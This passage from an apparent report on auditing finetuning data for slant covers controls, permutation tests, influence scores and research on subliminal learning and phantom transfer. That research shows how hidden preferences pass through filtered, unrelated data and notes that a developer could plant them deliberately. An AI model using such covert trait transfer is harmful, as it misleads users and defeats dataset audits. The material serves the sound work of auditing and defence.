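An auditor can use a small model to predict how a dataset will shift a large one, by training one copy of the small model on the dataset and another on a control, then asking both the same questions. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) offers some support for this method. It compared models with 57 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, with models of 760 million. Changes in the training data generally affected the two sizes in similar ways, although the small models took 175 times less computing. However, the paper compared prediction errors, and opinions might not carry over as well.

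A study of writing about animals comes closer to slant. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote pairs of short passages that described the same kind of scene but differed in one feature of the writing, such as moral vocabulary or hedging. For each of ten features, they trained one copy of a model on 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 matching passages without it. They did this five times each with Llama 3.2 1B and the larger Mistral 7B. They tested the models on 50 questions, each with two answers that used nearly the same words but took different positions on animal welfare. The table shows how much each feature raised the model's preference for the pro-animal answer.

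| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Nine of the ten effects had the same direction in both models, but their sizes differed. Certainty had the largest effect on the small model and almost none on the large one. So a small model seems to predict the direction of a dataset's effect fairly well, but its size poorly.

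The same experiment shows why an audit needs a control. The original Llama model had a preference score of 0.774 for the pro-animal answers. Training on passages with emotional words lowered the score to 0.656, while training on matching passages without those words lowered it to 0.485. Training on short passages had weakened the model's original preference, and the emotional words made the drop smaller. An auditor who compared only the first two scores would wrongly conclude that emotional writing makes a model less sympathetic to animals.

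Political tests have the same problem. According to *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), finetuning changed models' scores on the test, but it made no difference whether the training data was political.

The auditor also has to test a model's positions, not just its familiarity with the subject. Brazilek and Dunn first measured how well the trained models predicted text about animal welfare, and found strong effects for moral vocabulary and hedging. These effects nearly vanished when they rewrote the passages so that both versions used the same animal-welfare words, because the models had learned the vocabulary rather than the stance.

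Even with a good control, a test on a small model can miss a slant that affects a larger one. For the right-leaning economics answers, the annotator's scores for Gemma-3 would have given a developer no sign of GPT-4.1's rightward shift.

An auditor can adapt a method from *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) to test whether two models' answers differ by more than chance. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each model, and measures how similar the two averages are. A permutation test then checks whether the averages differ more than they would if the answers to each question were shuffled between the models. In tests on four commercial models, the method missed 10 of 454 changes and gave 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where nothing had changed.

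Kröger and Barkett changed only the models' system prompts. Two training runs on the same data can give different models because the order of the examples is random, and a test based on shuffling answers between models would flag that difference too. It is safer to train several copies on each dataset and shuffle whole copies instead. With three copies of each, there are 20 ways to divide the six into two groups of three, and every division has a mirror image that gives the same result. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%, so the result can never be significant at the 5% level. With four copies of each, there are 70 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is 2.9%.

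### Tracing answers back to training examples

If training does shift a model, the auditor will want to know which examples are responsible. The influence of an example is the change in the model's answer that would result from removing that example and training again. Retraining once for every example is far too expensive, so researchers estimate influence from gradients. A text's gradient describes how training would adjust the model's parameters to predict that text better. After one training step on an example, the model's error on a test answer falls by roughly

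η × ∇(test answer) · ∇(example)

where η is the size of the step and ∇ stands for the gradient. The dot product is large when both gradients point the same way, meaning that learning the example also makes the test answer more likely. Adding up these products over the training run gives the example a score.

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) tested this on political slant. They added 50 slanted examples about Joe Biden to LIMA, a finetuning set of about 1,000 examples, and did the same with abortion. Some of the slanted answers are mostly factual. One correctly names the return to the Paris climate agreement as a Biden initiative, then adds that critics think such efforts are "more about optics than effective change". Training Llama 3.1 8B on the combined sets raised negative answers by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion.

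They then ranked all the examples by their influence on ten test questions. The top fifth contained more than 60% of the slanted Biden examples, compared with 44% for an older method and 20% for a random ranking. The new method did better because it compares the whole spread of an example's scores during training instead of just the average. The ranking is useful for deciding what to read first, but only 30 or so of the roughly 210 examples in the top fifth would be slanted. It also changes from one training run to the next, although less than with the older method.

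The closest test of accurate but one-sided data is *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026), which studied 125 Wikipedia edits by a group of animal advocates. The edits are factual and follow Wikipedia's rules, but they add material on animal welfare to articles about fast-food chains, supermarkets and politicians. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on 118 of the edited passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages, five times in different orders. Each time, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare were all edits. For general questions about the same companies and politicians, four to six of the top ten were edits, about as many as expected by chance. The most influential edits tended to contain concrete, dated facts, such as a supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens by 2027.

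This shows that adding accurate text can affect what a model predicts, but it doesn't show that influence scores detect slant. The random passages were about other subjects, so a neutral passage on animal welfare might have scored just as high. Brazilek and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text, not what a chatbot would say.

The same technique failed when Brazilek and Dunn tried it on their matched passages, which differed in only one feature of the writing. As they increased the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000, the effects shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed direction between versions of the dataset. Two passages that differ by a few words have almost the same gradient, so random variation in training swamps the difference. An auditor looking for slanted framing faces the same difficulty.

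Checking the estimates takes a lot of compute. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, confirming the study's estimates by retraining took about 5,700 hours of GPU time. Different families of methods can also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their preferred claim. An auditor should therefore name the method before running it.

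Often no single training example explains a model's preference. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) searched the public finetuning data of the open model Olmo 3 7B for the sources of 1,590 of the model's strong preferences, such as always naming the same butterfly. They could trace only a small fraction to a specific example.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

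Reading a dataset can fail completely to predict how it will shift a model if another model wrote the data. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data whose content has nothing to do with that trait. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) told one model to love cats and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers, then trained a second copy of the same model on the rest. When they asked the second copy for its favourite animal, its answer was often cats.

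How often the model named cats depended on the training method. Each run used the same 25,800 number lists, with the learning rate chosen to give the strongest effect. The model named cats 3% of the time when all of its parameters were trained, and 87% of the time when only a very small add-on, known as a low-rank adapter, was trained. Adapters are a common way to save money on finetuning. An auditor who tested this dataset with full finetuning would have passed it, but a developer who then used it to train a small adapter would have got a model with a strong new preference for cats.

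*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It proposes that the instruction to love cats pushes the first model's activations in a certain direction, and that training on this model's output pushes the second model's activations in a similar direction. Researchers couldn't make a model prefer some animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, by pushing its activations, and preferences for those animals did not pass through the data either. This gives some support to the approach of Wang and colleagues, which also works by pushing activations.

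Part of that direction is specific to one model, so the effect should weaken when a different model is trained. As expected, Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models with numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also found transfer between different small models, for favourite trees and colours as well as animals.

Preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary text. In a variant called phantom transfer, a model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom or Catholicism, answers everyday instructions, and filters remove every answer that seems related to it. Feng and colleagues report that such data has passed preferences to models from other families, but that it keeps faint traces of the preference, which people and language models can often identify by reading it. So transfer that readers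 can't detect seems to depend heavily on a shared base model, since the data that works across families leaves more for them to detect.

An auditor should therefore ask which model wrote the answers and what instructions it had. If that model has a political lean and shares a base model with the one being trained, the lean could pass through answers that are all true, neutrally worded and evenly split between the sides. Nobody has shown this for tax policy, but the Reagan result shows that a preference for a politician can pass through text that doesn't mention him. A developer could also use the effect deliberately, so an auditor can't clear a dataset from an untrusted source by reading its content alone.

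### Other recipes and other questions

A prediction applies only to the base model and training recipe used to make it. When Graham and colleagues trained Gemma-3 on the right-leaning economics answers, doubling the size of the adapter roughly doubled the average shift, from −0.020 to −0.039. The left-leaning answers gave a shift of +0.060 with the smaller adapter and +0.087 with the larger one. An auditor should use the developer's own settings where possible, and repeat the test if the developer changes them.

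The result also depends on how the questions are worded. Vo and colleagues asked four models to make thousands of arbitrary choices, first directly and then within everyday situations. Only about a quarter of the strong preferences persisted when the wording changed. One model chose 42 in 73% of its replies when asked directly for a random number, but in only 13% when the request came in settings such as a raffle. Finetuning Olmo 3 raised the share of questions on which its preference depended on the wording from 8% to 25%, but the share on which its preference held across wordings rose only from 9.8% to 10.8%. A shift on one wording of a political question may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will answer real users.

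Direct questions can miss shifts as well. When asked to name a favourite animal in one word, some of the models that Feng and colleagues trained gave their own name, Qwen, but they mentioned the animal from their training in everyday answers. A shift can also spread to related preferences. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a model trained on data from another model that preferred one city also became fonder of other cities in the same region. An auditor who suspects a slant on taxes should also ask about public spending and regulation, and include tasks that don't call for an opinion, such as summarising a news story.

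A shift doesn't prove that the data was slanted, either. The reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained to prefer true statements moved left even though nobody had slanted their training data. If the tax dataset moved a model to the right, the cause might be the three-to-one mix of findings, the tone of the answers or the political lean of the model that wrote them. To isolate the effect of the mix, the auditor could train a second copy on 100 findings from each side, drawn from the same pool, with answers written by the same model in the same tone.
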